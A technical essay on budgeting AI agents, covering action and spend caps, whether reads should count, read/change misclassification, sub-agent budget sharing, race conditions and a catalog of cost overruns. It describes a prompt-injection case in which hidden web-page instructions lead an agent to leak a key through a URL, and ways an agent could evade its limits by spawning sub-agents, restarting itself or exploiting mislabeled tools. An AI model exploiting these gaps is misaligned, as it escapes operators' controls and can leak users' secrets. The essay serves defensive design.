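Companies also set caps for employees. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* cites a Bloomberg report from early November 2026 that Apple was limiting each engineer to $200 of AI use a day and might limit other staff to $25. The advertising agency PMG has a limit of $50 a day. Over 21 working days, Apple's engineer limit comes to $4,200 and PMG's limit to $1,050. Fastly's example of $400 a month equals two days at Apple's engineer limit, so that limit would probably affect only very heavy users and runaway agents.

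Supporters argue that a limit makes people consider whether a task needs AI. The head of innovation at Roast, another agency, says its cap has stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive work that ordinary software might do better. A cap also helps managers notice unusual use. At PMG, people who reach the limit more than once get either a larger budget or advice about other models.

Critics worry that caps discourage experiments, which are hard to justify in advance. Both sides expect AI prices to rise. Supporters want staff to learn restraint before that happens, while critics want them to find good uses for AI while it is still cheap. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from executives describing their own policies, and none of it compares what capped and uncapped teams produced.

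Daily caps also work poorly when spending varies from day to day. An engineer with a $200 limit who needs $300 on Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday has to stop on Tuesday, even though the limit allows $400 over the two days. A weekly cap of $1,000 would avoid this, but it would let a faulty agent spend all of it in one night. A company could set a weekly cap for people and a much lower daily cap for the agents they leave running.

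Brainlabs, also an agency, uses checkpoints instead of hard caps. Employees who reach the top of a spending tier show their work to their department head, who moves them up a tier if the work is good. This seems sensible for people, because it ties the budget to results and doesn't punish productive heavy users.

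## Why reads are often unlimited, and what an unlimited reader can do

Many action budgets do not count read operations, which are tool calls meant to return information without changing anything. An agent limited to 20 actions an hour can therefore open thousands of files in that hour. A spend cap still covers everything the agent reads, because the provider charges for the text the model processes.

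*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to test agents that keep a live online service running while faults keep appearing. The agent has 19 tools. Ten only read information, such as logs or source code, and one files incident reports. Calls to these eleven don't count toward the action budget. The other eight restart, reconfigure or repair parts of the service, and the benchmark limits how many of those calls the agent can make per run.

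### The case for exempting reads

An action budget limits how much an agent can change before somebody notices. Reading a file doesn't change it, so counting reads uses up the budget without preventing any damage. It also makes the log less useful, because an operator who checks once an hour learns more from 20 changes than from two changes and 18 file reads.

An agent also needs to look before it acts. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a group of machines), agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a repair. Depending on the agent, repairs worked in 68% to 89% of cases when the diagnosis was right and 22% to 62% when it was wrong. One agent, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. An agent that looks too little may therefore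 make more changes, more of them useless. Hard faults probably cause both wrong diagnoses and failed repairs, though, so these figures don't show how much extra reading would help.

A budget that counts reads also makes it harder for an agent to check its changes. An agent that has used its twentieth and last action to edit a configuration file can't open the file to check the edit until an earlier action expires, which may take most of an hour. An agent can make the most changes under such a budget by never reading, because each read uses an action that could have made a change.

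### How much agents read

Reads are the majority in some recent measurements, but the share depends heavily on the task.

In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of runs in which agents develop research ideas, opening files and fetching material from the web made up 87.7% of tool calls. Searching for local files made up 2.8%, and writing and editing the other 9.5%. The agents typically requested three calls at a time. If every call counted against a budget of 20 actions, such an agent would run out after about seven turns, having made about two changes. In *SREGym*, commands that only read the state of the Kubernetes system made up 60% to 72% of tool calls.

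The share of reads is less clear in coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, with nearly two million tool calls, from developers who had agreed to log them. Tools that clearly read or search made up 23% of the calls, and tools that edit or write files made up 16%. Another 46% were shell commands, which the study doesn't separate into reads and changes. One of its categories contains `ls` and `cat`, which list and print files, along with `rm`, which deletes them. Reads could therefore make up anywhere from 23% to about 69% of the calls.

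Some agents mostly write. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents produce code or tests from a specification that is usually a single file. They spend the first few steps reading and searching, then mainly write and run code. Writing made up 60% of the actions of Opus, an Anthropic model.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked public tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Tools that can change something rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This doesn't disprove the claim that agents mostly read, because Stein measured usage by downloads and couldn't observe which tools the agents called. Much of the growth also came from tools that control a whole browser or computer, which Stein counts as action tools even though an agent may use a browser mainly to read.

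An exemption for reads matters a great deal to an agent that does research or diagnoses problems, but much less to one that writes code from a short specification.

### How a program decides what a read is

Exempting reads from a limit works only if the system can reliably tell reads from changes. The simplest method is for a programmer to label each tool or operation, but programmers get some labels wrong. The *Commit graph* of ZeroClaw records a case in which the program classed listing a Git project's branches as both read-only and needing write access. On February 18, 2026, the developers removed the operation from the write-access list so that a read-only agent could use it. That error only blocked a harmless operation, but mislabeling a change as a read would let the agent make that change without counting it toward the limit.

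Even a carefully assigned read-only label can be wrong for some calls. Opening an email returns its contents but may also mark it as read, and its owner may then overlook it.

For web requests, a program can use the HTTP method to tell reads from writes. The HTTP standard calls a method safe if a client that uses it isn't asking the server to change anything. GET, which browsers use to open pages, is safe, while POST, which is usually used to submit forms, isn't. But a server can still change something when it receives a GET request. Opening a link in an email can confirm an order or cancel a subscription, and a single-use download link stops working after the first visit.

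A rule based on methods can also misclassify reads as changes. Requests in GraphQL, a query language that many services offer, normally use POST even when they only fetch data, so such a rule would count them all as changes. The code-hosting site GitHub checks the contents of the request instead. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, in a copy from July 2026, a GraphQL request counts as 5 points if it contains a mutation, which is GraphQL's term for a change, and 1 point if it doesn't.

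In the Model Context Protocol, a server can mark each tool it offers with a read-only hint. The hint is off by default, so omitting it only makes a read look like a change. A false hint is more dangerous, because a malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the protocol's specification, programs should not base decisions on hints from servers they don't trust. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping a separate list of approved read tools, but has to check the list whenever a server changes its tools.

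A program can also examine the text of a shell command. ZeroClaw's early 2026 code does this to decide which commands need approval, sorting them into low, medium and high risk by their names and a few of their arguments. `find`, which searches for files, is low-risk, and the code refuses the most common options for running another program on the results. It doesn't check for `-delete`, which deletes every file found, so the code as written would let a supervised agent delete files without approval. `cargo test` is also low-risk, although it runs whatever code the project's tests contain. Every use of `curl` is high-risk, even if it only downloads a page.

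ZeroClaw counts every shell command as one action, whatever its risk, so these errors affect approval but not the budget. If a program used the same check to decide which commands to exempt from the budget, an agent could delete any number of files without using an action.

Tools that run code are even harder to label as reads or changes. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared office workspaces, Gemini 3.8 made 8,700 tool calls over 180 runs, and 87.6% of them went to a single tool that runs code. The model used it partly to search files and inspect spreadsheets. Either label will be wrong for some calls. If the program treats the tool as a read, changes made in Python don't count toward the limit, and if it treats the tool as a change, every look at a spreadsheet uses up an action. All 180 runs were under attack, so the mix of calls may be different in ordinary work.

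The cautious rule is to count every action against the budget unless the program can positively identify it as a read. A mistake then wastes some of the budget but doesn't let the agent make uncounted changes.

### How ZeroClaw came to charge for reading files

Under ZeroClaw's general rule in the early 2026 code, a call labeled "read" passes the security check immediately, whatever the autonomy level and however many actions the agent has taken. A call labeled "act" needs an autonomy level above read-only and room in the hourly budget. In the code's tests, for example, searching long-term memory is a read and saving a note is an action, so an agent can search any number of times.

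Within three days of the first release, ZeroClaw (2026) began limiting its file-reading tool. On February 15, 2026, it restricted the tool to files of up to 10 MB. Early the next day, the commit *fix(security): enforce action budget checks in file_read* made file reads count against the action budget. The new code bypasses the general rule, which would have let every read through, and calls the action counter directly. Tests in the commit confirm that an agent with a budget of zero can't read a file and that an agent at the read-only level can. The budget applies to read-only agents too, so they had a default limit of 20 file reads an hour.

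That version still did not count requests for missing files against the budget, the gap described earlier. ZeroClaw's *fix(security): move record_action before canonicalize in file_read* closed the gap later the same day and includes a test to check that trying to read a nonexistent file uses some of the budget.

The developers explained why failed reads should count against the budget, but they gave no reason for counting successful ones beyond calling the change a security fix. They probably wanted to slow down a hijacked agent that reads files one at a time.

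The limit on testing paths slows such an agent less than it appears to, because a shell command counts as one action however much it reads. With ZeroClaw's default list of allowed commands, an agent can list every file in the workspace with one `find`, or search all of them for the word "password" with one `grep -r`. The limit matters most for an agent without a shell, such as one at the read-only level, where the code blocks every shell command.

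Agents doing ordinary work lose more when reads count against the budget. An agent that needs 19 to 28 reads before its first repair, as in *SREGym*, would use most or all of the default budget on those reads. This may help explain why the team mentioned earlier raised its limit to something like 10,000. A limit that high no longer restricts changes either, so counting reads can weaken the protection the budget was meant to provide.

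### OpenClaw limits administrative writes only

OpenClaw, another open-source agent program, has a much narrower limit. According to a July 2026 copy of its *Rate limiting* documentation page, the server restricts requests that change the program itself, such as editing the configuration, installing a plugin or running an update. Each type of request has its own limit of 30 a minute for each combination of device and internet address, and operators can't change that number.

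The documentation describes this limit as "not a security boundary", because anyone who can make these requests already has administrator rights. Its purpose is to interrupt a runaway loop that repeats an expensive operation. A loop that edits the configuration every second gets 30 edits through in a minute and then receives an error with the wait time.

It would be weak protection against an attacker. An agent that alternates between two types of request can make 60 a minute, and replacing the server process clears the counts, which are kept only in memory. None of the six limits that OpenClaw's server enforces applies to ordinary tool calls, such as reading or writing a file, so the server exempts most changes as well as reads.

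### Model tokens

The most common drawback of unlimited reading is the money it costs. Agents in *SREGym* averaged between 413,000 and 1.98 million tokens per problem, depending on the agent, the model and the conditions. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price of $2 per million tokens, without caching, the higher figure comes to almost $4, so a $5 daily cap would cover only one such problem a day.

Much of the difference comes from how the agents read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 1.81 times as many tokens as Stratus with the same model. Stratus filters logs and measurements first and passes only the relevant parts to the model. The general coding agents aren't designed for such large amounts of data.

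A hard spend cap limits this cost whether or not reads count as actions, and it also covers the repeated charges for text that stays in the conversation. But an agent that reaches the cap can't do anything until the cap resets. If the agent uses up a $5 cap on reading by noon, it can't make the change it was reading for. An attacker who can get the agent to read long documents can use this to keep it from working.

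Limits on each run reduce that risk. Tian and colleagues leave reads free but stop each run after 110 seconds. One of their agents also stops after ten steps or 150,000 tokens. A long search can still use up a whole run, but the agent runs again two minutes later.

### Secrets

When an agent reads a password, the text goes to the model provider and stays in the conversation, where the model may later copy it into a message or a file. A limit on the number of reads hardly helps, because a single read is enough to expose a password. An agent limited to 20 reads an hour could still open every file in a typical folder of keys.

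Permissions are a better way to protect sensitive data. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, reading logs is free, but the agent is forbidden to read a protected secret or delete the whole deployment. A single attempt at either halves its score for the run, even if the benchmark blocks it. By default, ZeroClaw restricts the agent's file tools to the workspace and blocks the folders that usually hold login keys and Amazon cloud credentials.

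Path rules don't protect secrets stored in permitted places. Programmers often keep keys in a file named `.env` in the project folder, and ZeroClaw's early 2026 list of forbidden paths doesn't include it. Service settings can contain secrets too. Tian and colleagues create some of their faults by changing a connection password written directly into a service's deployment settings, and the agent can view the current settings with a free tool. Zhang's Agent libOS, described earlier, uses labels that stay with sensitive data. These would catch more of these cases, but someone still has to mark the data as sensitive. It is more reliable to move secrets out of anything the agent can read and give the agent keys with few rights.

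### Load on outside services

Unlike reading a local file, reading from a website or an online service puts load on someone else's servers, and the operator may respond by blocking the agent's owner.

GitHub allows an ordinary user 5,000 requests an hour through its REST API, the interface that programs use, and reads count in full. Requests that apps make on the user's behalf come out of the same allowance. An agent making two requests a second would use it up in about 42 minutes and block the user's other tools until the allowance resets. GitHub also limits processing time to 90 seconds for every 60 seconds of real time, so it can refuse even a smaller number of requests if they are slow. A program that keeps sending requests after being refused may be banned.

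A spend cap doesn't count this load. A list of permitted domains determines which services the agent can contact, but not how often. The service's own limit protects the service, and the operator finds out about it when something stops working. Reads to outside services therefore need their own rate limit, set below the service's. If the service permits separate accounts, giving the agent one would also avoid using up the owner's allowance.

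### Addresses that carry data out

A web request always sends some data, because it includes the address. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to read a key file, add its contents to the end of an `example.net` address and open that address. If the agent follows them, a classifier based on HTTP methods treats the request as a read because it uses GET, but whoever runs `example.net` can find the key in the server's log.

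An action budget wouldn't prevent this even if it counted reads, because many keys are short enough to fit in one web address, and 20 requests can carry several kilobytes. The request may also be hard to notice in a research agent's log, since web retrieval made up 36.5% of the tool calls in *IdeaTrail*.

A list of permitted domains blocks requests to any other site. This works well for an agent that needs only a few services, but a research agent needs much of the web. A permitted site can also redirect a request to another site, so the program has to check every redirect. Some permitted domains host pages or storage for many customers, any of whom could be the attacker.

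In Zhang's system, every operation declares whether data flows in, out, both or neither. Reading a local file only brings data in. A web request can also send data out, so it must pass a second check. The operator's software keeps the list of trusted recipients, and the model can't add to it. If the agent has read sensitive data, anything it sends later is also labeled sensitive, even if the model doesn't appear to have used that data. Before the agent can send such content to certain recipients, a person must approve the exact content, and each approval works only once.

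This approach addresses the difference between opening a file and opening a web page, which both count as reads. But it depends on correct labels. By default, an unlisted recipient can receive data with the normal sensitivity label, so a key in an unmarked file could still leak. The system also doesn't guarantee that a trusted recipient won't pass data on. After an agent opens one sensitive file, it may need a person's approval even for harmless requests for the rest of the conversation.

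### A separate allowance for reads

An operator can also count reads separately, with a higher limit, instead of counting them like other actions or not at all. *API Rate Limiting for AI Agents*, an undated product page by the vendor SafeClaw, gives a sample rule that allows 200 file reads a minute and describes them as cheap and low-risk. This limit equals 12,000 reads an hour, so it can only interrupt very fast loops.

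The agents in *IdeaTrail* made about 9.5 reads for each change. At that rate, an agent with a budget of 20 changes an hour would need roughly 190 reads an hour, so a limit of 200 would let it work normally. A loop that reads something every five seconds would hit that limit after about 17 minutes. A coding agent could probably manage with fewer reads. Web requests should have a lower limit than local file reads, since they can send data out and put load on other people's services.

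The system counts reads and changes separately, so the agent can make up to 20 changes an hour no matter how much it reads. It can't trade unused reads for extra changes.

### Limits on bytes

A limit on the number of reads counts a one-line note and a 10 MB log equally. ZeroClaw's size limit helps a little, but 20 reads an hour can still total 200 MB. At about four bytes per token, a 10 MB file would be 2.5 million tokens, which would cost $5 at Sonnet 5.5's input price if the program could pass all of it to the model.

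Zhang's system limits how many bytes the agent reads from files and writes to them, and the size of requests to outside tools and their responses. A byte limit tracks the cost of reading more closely than a limit on the number of reads. An allowance of 2 MB is about 500,000 tokens, which cost $1 the first time the model processes them. A byte limit also catches a single search command that returns the contents of a thousand files.

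The size of a web page or search result is often unknown before it arrives. The program can reserve a maximum, as it would for the cost of a model call, or cut off the response at the limit. A cut can remove text the agent needed, so the program should add a note for the model that the text is incomplete.

Byte limits do almost nothing to protect secrets, because a password may take up 20 bytes, far less than any useful limit on how much an agent can read or send.

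### Weighted points

The third alternative is a single budget in which reads use fewer points than changes. GitHub's REST API counts most reads as 1 point and most requests that change something as 5. It allows 900 points a minute, enough for 900 reads, 180 changes or a mixture. An August 2026 copy of GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* confirms these point values. Some REST requests have other values, which GitHub doesn't publish.

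An operator could apply the same point values to an agent by replacing the limit of 20 actions an hour with one of 100 points an hour. The sliding window works as before, except that the program adds up the points for recent calls instead of counting the calls.

Suppose the agent is repairing a fault and first makes 28 reads, which use 28 points. Each repair then uses 5 points, and the five reads to check it use another 5, so the remaining 72 points are enough for seven repairs with their checks. By the end, the agent has made 63 reads and seven changes, using 98 points. If every call counted as one action toward a limit of 20, the agent would have reached the limit before the first repair.

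| Scheme | Most changes in an hour | Most reads in an hour | Changes still possible after 28 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 actions, reads cost one each | 20 | 20 | none, as the budget runs out after 20 reads |
| 20 changes, reads free | 20 | no limit | 20 |
| 20 changes and 200 reads, counted separately | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 100 points, 1 for a read and 5 for a change | 20 | 100 | 14 |
| 290 points, same prices | 58 | 290 | 52 |

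The last row shows a weakness of a shared pool, which is that a budget large enough for a careful agent lets a careless one make nearly three times as many changes. An agent that makes 9.5 reads for each change needs 14.5 points per change, so 20 changes take 290 points. If it stops reading, the same 290 points cover 58 changes.

GitHub deals with this by adding separate limits on requests that create content, normally 80 a minute and 500 an hour. The hourly limit is a tenth of the 5,000 total requests an ordinary user can make an hour.

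Reads can also block changes, even when each read uses only one point. Once the agent has used all 100 points on reads, the points come back one at a time as the reads expire. If a background part of the agent keeps using each point for another read, the agent never accumulates the five points it needs for a change. The program could prevent this by reserving some points for changes.

The point values also need a reason. GitHub sets its limits to prevent abuse and keep its service available, and nothing suggests that deleting a file on the operator's computer is five times as serious as reading one. Points make most sense when calls use the same resource, such as computing time or money. Separate counters for reads and changes are simpler and give a firmer guarantee for an operator who wants at most 20 changes an hour and enough reading to make them well.

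## Sharing one budget among sub-agents and parallel calls

Limits of 20 actions an hour and $5 a day apply to each counter, so *k* agents with separate counters can together take 20*k* actions an hour and spend 5*k* dollars a day. If a main agent starts one sub-agent on each of its ten turns, the resulting 11 agents could take 220 actions an hour and spend $55 a day. According to an August report by METR, the evaluation behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, involved about 1,200 agents. At 20 actions an hour each, a group that size could take 24,000 actions an hour.

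Separate counters also let an agent get around its own limit. Once it has used its 20 actions, it can start a sub-agent to take 20 more.

A limit on the whole group prevents this, but one busy sub-agent can then use up the whole budget. An operator can set both kinds of limit, for example 20 actions an hour for the group and 8 for any one agent. It then takes at least three agents to use up the group's limit.

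### How one counter becomes several

In ZeroClaw's early 2026 code, copying the action tracker produces an independent counter that starts with the same history. This was deliberate, since ZeroClaw's commit of February 13, 2026 lists a test for it. Suppose an agent with a limit of 20 actions an hour has taken 8, and the program copies its tracker for three sub-agents. Each of the four counters has room for 12 more actions, so the group can reach 8 + 4 × 12 = 56 within the hour. After the first 8 entries expire, the group can take 80 an hour. Building a new tracker from the configuration file allows slightly more actions at first, because the new counter starts empty.

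Rust, the language ZeroClaw is written in, also lets several parts of a program share one counter through a pointer called an `Arc`. Copies of the pointer all refer to the same counter. Programmers use `clone` to copy either the tracker or the pointer, so four agents can get 20 actions an hour between them if the code clones the pointer, or 80 if it clones the tracker.

In ZeroClaw's newer code, sub-agents share their parent's tracker. According to ZeroClaw's undated documentation, a sub-agent normally gets a pointer to its parent's security policy, including the counts of actions and cost. The program can also give a sub-agent its own policy, but the sub-agent still uses the parent's tracker, and the program rejects any policy that raises the action or cost limit above the parent's. According to a comment in the code, a sub-agent could otherwise bypass the parent's limits by starting from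 zero.

When agents share a tracker, the parent's actions can use up a sub-agent's lower limit. Suppose the parent has a limit of 20 and the sub-agent has a limit of 5. If the program compares the shared count with the sub-agent's limit, the sub-agent can act only while all the agents together have taken fewer than 5 actions. If the parent has already taken 8, the sub-agent can't act at all. To give the sub-agent 5 actions of its own, the program would need a second counter for only the sub-agent's calls.

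When agents share a budget and the code records refused attempts, a sub-agent that retries every two minutes can keep itself, its parent and its siblings locked out.

The newer tracker's name, `PerSenderTracker`, suggests that it counts separately for each person who writes to the agent. If so, ten people in a chat channel could together trigger 200 actions an hour, even though every sub-agent shares its parent's count. ironclaw 0.24.0 similarly keeps separate counts for each user and tool. Sub-agents share those counts if they run under the same user name, but one with a new name would start from zero.

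### Restarts and saved copies

A counter kept only in memory is lost when the program stops. An agent that takes 20 actions at 12:59 can take 20 more at 13:00 if the program restarts in between. Many operators use a service manager that restarts a crashed program automatically. If the program crashes every five minutes, the agent can take about 240 actions an hour, and it may well be repeating the same ones. If the daily spending total is also kept only in memory, the agent can spend another $5 after each restart.

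ironclaw's developers state that their limits reset on restart, which they consider acceptable for a first version. That seems reasonable for a limit per minute, because the program loses little history. It is harder to accept for an hourly limit, and an agent with permission to restart its own program could clear the count whenever it liked.

The program can avoid this by writing each action to disk before running it. ZeroClaw's early tracker would need a different clock for that, because its forward-only clock may restart at each boot. Saved entries need an ordinary date and time from the system clock, which somebody can change. A program that saves its counts should therefore check at startup for entries dated in the future, a sign that the clock has moved back.

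Some systems also save a whole agent so that it can continue later. If the saved copy includes 15 unused actions and the program starts three agents from it, the three have 45 actions between them. Zhang's Agent libOS prevents this by reserving the saved budget out of what the current parent has left, so the copies must fit within the parent's remaining budget no matter how many the program starts.

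### The race on a shared balance

Even a shared total can fail to enforce the cap if the program adds each cost only after the call. For example, if the agents have spent $4 of a $5 cap and two sub-agents each start an 80-cent call at the same time, both calls can pass the check and bring the total to $5.60.

1. The program checks the total for sub-agent A, finds $1 left and sends A's call.
2. While A waits for its answer, the program checks the total for sub-agent B. It still finds $1 left, because it hasn't added A's cost yet.
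3. It sends B's call.
4. A's answer arrives and the program adds 80 cents, for a total of $4.80.
5. B's answer arrives and the program adds another 80 cents, for a total of $5.60.

Both calls passed the check, and together they took spending 60 cents over the cap. The error is larger if the program stores the remaining balance and calculates the new value from the old reading. A's code subtracts 80 cents from its $1 reading and stores 20 cents, and B's code does the same. The record now shows 20 cents left, so another 20-cent call would pass even though the agents are already over the cap.

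The race can happen even on a single thread. Python's `asyncio` runs many tasks on one thread and switches to another whenever the current one waits. A model call takes seconds, long enough for every other sub-agent to pass the check. Testing one sub-agent at a time won't reveal the race.

Reserving the money under a lock prevents the race. After the program reserves 80 cents for A, only 20 cents remain, so it refuses B's call. It releases the lock before sending A's call. Holding the lock until the answer arrived would also be safe, but the sub-agents would have to run one at a time.

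### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan tested this race with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The cap was 60 thousandths of a cent in most versions, a call cost 23, and the program's estimate for a call was 31.

| Version | Cap | Calls made, of 3 | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
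| Rust, cap split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, cap split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The uncoordinated version went over the cap every time, while the three disciplined designs never did, including the one tested at two caps. Spending is much lower in the last row because Khan used a shorter prompt there, which he acknowledges is a flaw in the comparison.

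As in Khan's single-agent tests, the 30 runs of each version amount to little more than one observation. The result also depends on the cap: three calls cost 69, so the uncoordinated version exceeds a cap of 60 but not one of 69 or 100, which Khan confirmed by varying the cap. The experiment shows that the race can happen in ordinary-looking code, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in real programs. Khan wrote the faulty code himself to reproduce a pattern from bug reports.

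The versions that stayed under the cap of 60 made fewer calls than it allowed. The locked versions refused the second call because two reservations came to 62, although the two calls would have cost only 46. Once the first call had finished, the locked Python version had 37 left, enough to reserve a second call if a sub-agent had tried again. Splitting the cap gave each sub-agent 20, less than the estimate for one call, so the group did no work.

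### What the Rust compiler rejects

In Khan's Rust library, only one part of a program can own a budget at a time. After a parent agent passes its budget to a sub-agent, the parent can't use it. The library has no operation for copying a budget. To divide one, the programmer calls `split`, which replaces the original with two smaller budgets that add up to the same amount.

Khan translated the faulty Python pattern into Rust in three ways. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one tried to copy it, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three before the program could run. The locked Python version had the same spending result, but only because Khan remembered to write the lock correctly. With the Rust library, leaving out that step causes a compile error rather than overspending.

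The guarantee applies only to code that uses the library's budget type. Rust would still accept a program with the same race if it kept the balance as an ordinary number behind a lock, took the lock to check the balance before a call, and took it again afterward to subtract the cost. The library allows only approved places in the code to create the first budget. Khan warns that outside libraries can contain code exempt from the compiler's usual checks, which could forge a budget.

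### Other languages and several machines

None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog of overruns uses Rust, and most of their users write Python, which has no equivalent of Rust's ownership check. Khan's Python version marks a budget as used and raises an error if the program tries to use it again, so it catches the mistake only when that line runs. He also wrote an experimental plug-in for a tool that checks Python code before it runs, but he describes it as an extra defence, not a replacement for the Rust checks. For a Python programmer, the lesson is to put the reservation and its lock in one function and send every model call through it.

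The Rust checks also apply only within one running program. If an operator runs the same program on three machines, each can create its own $5 budget, and the compiler won't report an error. A lock in one machine's memory doesn't restrict the others either. To share a budget, the machines need a counter that all of them can reach, or an agreed share for each. Khan sketches a central service that would lend money to each machine, but he hasn't tested one in production.

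### Three ways to share a budget

The first design in the table divides the budget before the sub-agents start. Agent libOS uses the second, which charges each call to the agent that made it and to every agent above it. The third keeps one counter at a gateway.

| Design | Budget that may go unused | Added delay | If the counter is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split in advance | each sub-agent's unspent share | almost none | each sub-agent continues on its own share |
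| Charge every ancestor | open reservations | one update per level | no new call can start |
| Central counter | open reservations, if the gateway makes them | a network round trip | the operator's setting decides |

Suppose a main agent splits a $5 cap in advance, giving each of five sub-agents $1. One needs $3 for its work and the others need 25 cents each. The $4 total fits within the cap, but the sub-agent that needs $3 stops at $1, so the group spends $2 and leaves $3 unused. Khan's library can merge budgets, so sub-agents that finish early could return their money, but the one that ran out would have to wait for them.

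High estimates make this worse, because every share has to cover at least one full reservation. In Khan's trial with the Rig framework, four sub-agents drew on one pool of 5 cents, making 23 calls and spending 4 cents. If each call needed a reservation of about 1 cent, as in his single-agent trial, four separate shares of 1.25 cents would have allowed only two calls each, or eight in total. The pool was less fair, though, because it served requests in the order they arrived, and the sub-agents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The trial was a single run. The pool relied on a lock while the program ran, and the compiler only prevented sub-agents from copying or reusing their reservations.

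Splitting an hourly action budget requires more care than splitting money. Five sub-agents with 4 actions an hour each can take at most 20 in any hour. But if one uses its 4 actions at 12:59 and finishes, the main agent has to wait until 13:59, not 13:00, to give those actions to a new sub-agent. It therefore has to keep the history of every share it hands out.

**Charging every ancestor.** In Zhang's system, each charge applies to the agent that made the call and to every agent above it. Suppose the main agent has an allowance of 20 tool calls and its two sub-agents, A and B, have 15 each. If A makes 12 calls, the main agent has 8 left, so B can make only 8 even though its own limit is 15. If A starts another agent, that agent's calls count against A's limit too.

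The sub-agents' limits can add up to more than the main agent's because the main agent's limit still applies. Much less of the budget goes unused than with fixed shares, and neither sub-agent can use all 20 calls. The two could still compete for the last few calls, so the order of their requests can affect which task finishes.

The program has to check and update the whole chain as one step. If it charged sub-agent A and then found that the main agent had no budget left, it would have to undo the first charge. If it checked each level separately, two sub-agents could both claim the last of the budget at the top. The top of the chain is also a bottleneck, since every call has to update it. Zhang doesn't measure how long these updates take and makes no claim about the system's speed.

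Agent libOS keeps its durable reservations in a database and allows only one running copy to write to it at a time. Agents under that copy can share a budget, but a second copy on another machine can't share it. Because the system has to record a reservation before it sends the call, a database failure stops new calls.

A gateway with a **central counter** can apply one cap to agents on any number of machines. It doesn't need to divide the money in advance, so a busy sub-agent can use what the others leave. If the gateway adds costs only after each call, as Cloudflare's does, it holds no money back but allows the race described above. If it reserves money before each call, that money is tied up only while the call is running.

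The network round trip adds little time to a model call that takes several seconds. It matters more for local actions, because asking a server for permission to rename a file could take longer than renaming it. That is another reason to keep the action budget in the agent program when all the agents run on one machine.

### Failing open or closed

A limiter that can't reach its counter must either refuse the next call (fail closed) or let it through without a limit (fail open).

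If the gateway is down and the agents have no other route to the provider, no model calls get through, whether it is set to fail open or closed. The setting matters when the gateway is running but its database is down. In that case, Anthropic's gateway, described earlier, fails open by default.

Failing open becomes more expensive as the number of agents grows. Ten agents that each make a 20-cent call every five seconds spend $24 a minute, so a ten-minute outage would cost $240 despite a $5 cap. Failing closed costs nothing in model calls, but it stops every agent, possibly in the middle of a task, and anyone who can take down the database can stop them all. Failing closed is usually acceptable for unattended agents, but a company whose staff are waiting for answers might prefer to fail open, with a monthly cap at the provider to limit the damage.

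As a compromise, the central service in Khan's sketch would lend each machine a small part of the budget in advance. With a $5 cap and five machines, it could lend each machine 50 cents and immediately deduct the total of $2.50 from the cap. During an outage, each machine could spend what it had borrowed and would then stop, so total spending would stay within $5. The machines would also contact the service only when they needed more money or had spending to report, instead of before every call. Each loan has to cover at least one reservation, or the machine can't make any calls.

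The hard case is a machine that stops responding. It may have crashed with 40 cents unspent, or it may have lost its connection and still be spending. If the service lends the 40 cents to another machine, both could spend it. The service can avoid this by treating the whole loan as spent until the machine reports back, but if the machine never does, the unspent money can't be used. It can also set an expiry time, after which the machine must not start new calls. The service then has to wait for any running calls to finish, and allow for differences between the two clocks, before it lends the money again.

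## Which failures each limit stops and which it misses

An agent limited to 20 actions an hour and $5 a day can still delete a company's database, because that takes one action and perhaps a few cents of model use. The limits work much better against repetition, the most common cause of budget overruns in Khan's catalog.

### Khan's catalog of overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". He found 167 candidates dated 2023 to April 2026 and kept 110. He counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun and described its symptoms. The other 47 include 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

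| Main cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the program silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

A limit on the number of calls does little about growing context or images, because they make each call larger without adding calls. In one entry, a single model call processed up to 2 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $4, most of a $5 daily cap.

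A spend cap inside the agent program can fail when its cost figures are missing or wrong, though a cap at the provider doesn't have this problem. Khan's argument that a working spend cap limits the cost of all eight causes is therefore too strong for the 22 entries about poor visibility of costs.

The reported losses are mostly modest. The largest is about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days, which a $5 daily cap would have limited to about $20. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but a collection of overruns is unlikely to include such cases.

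The catalog shows that these failures recur, but not how common they are, because Khan chose the projects partly for having them. Each project needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either a budget setting or an issue title that mentioned overspending. The catalog omits closed products such as Cursor, and 33 of its 110 entries come from the LangChain family. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found 63 qualifying issues in 12 of them. However, he classified those issues by himself and read only 186 of the 3,461 he had collected.

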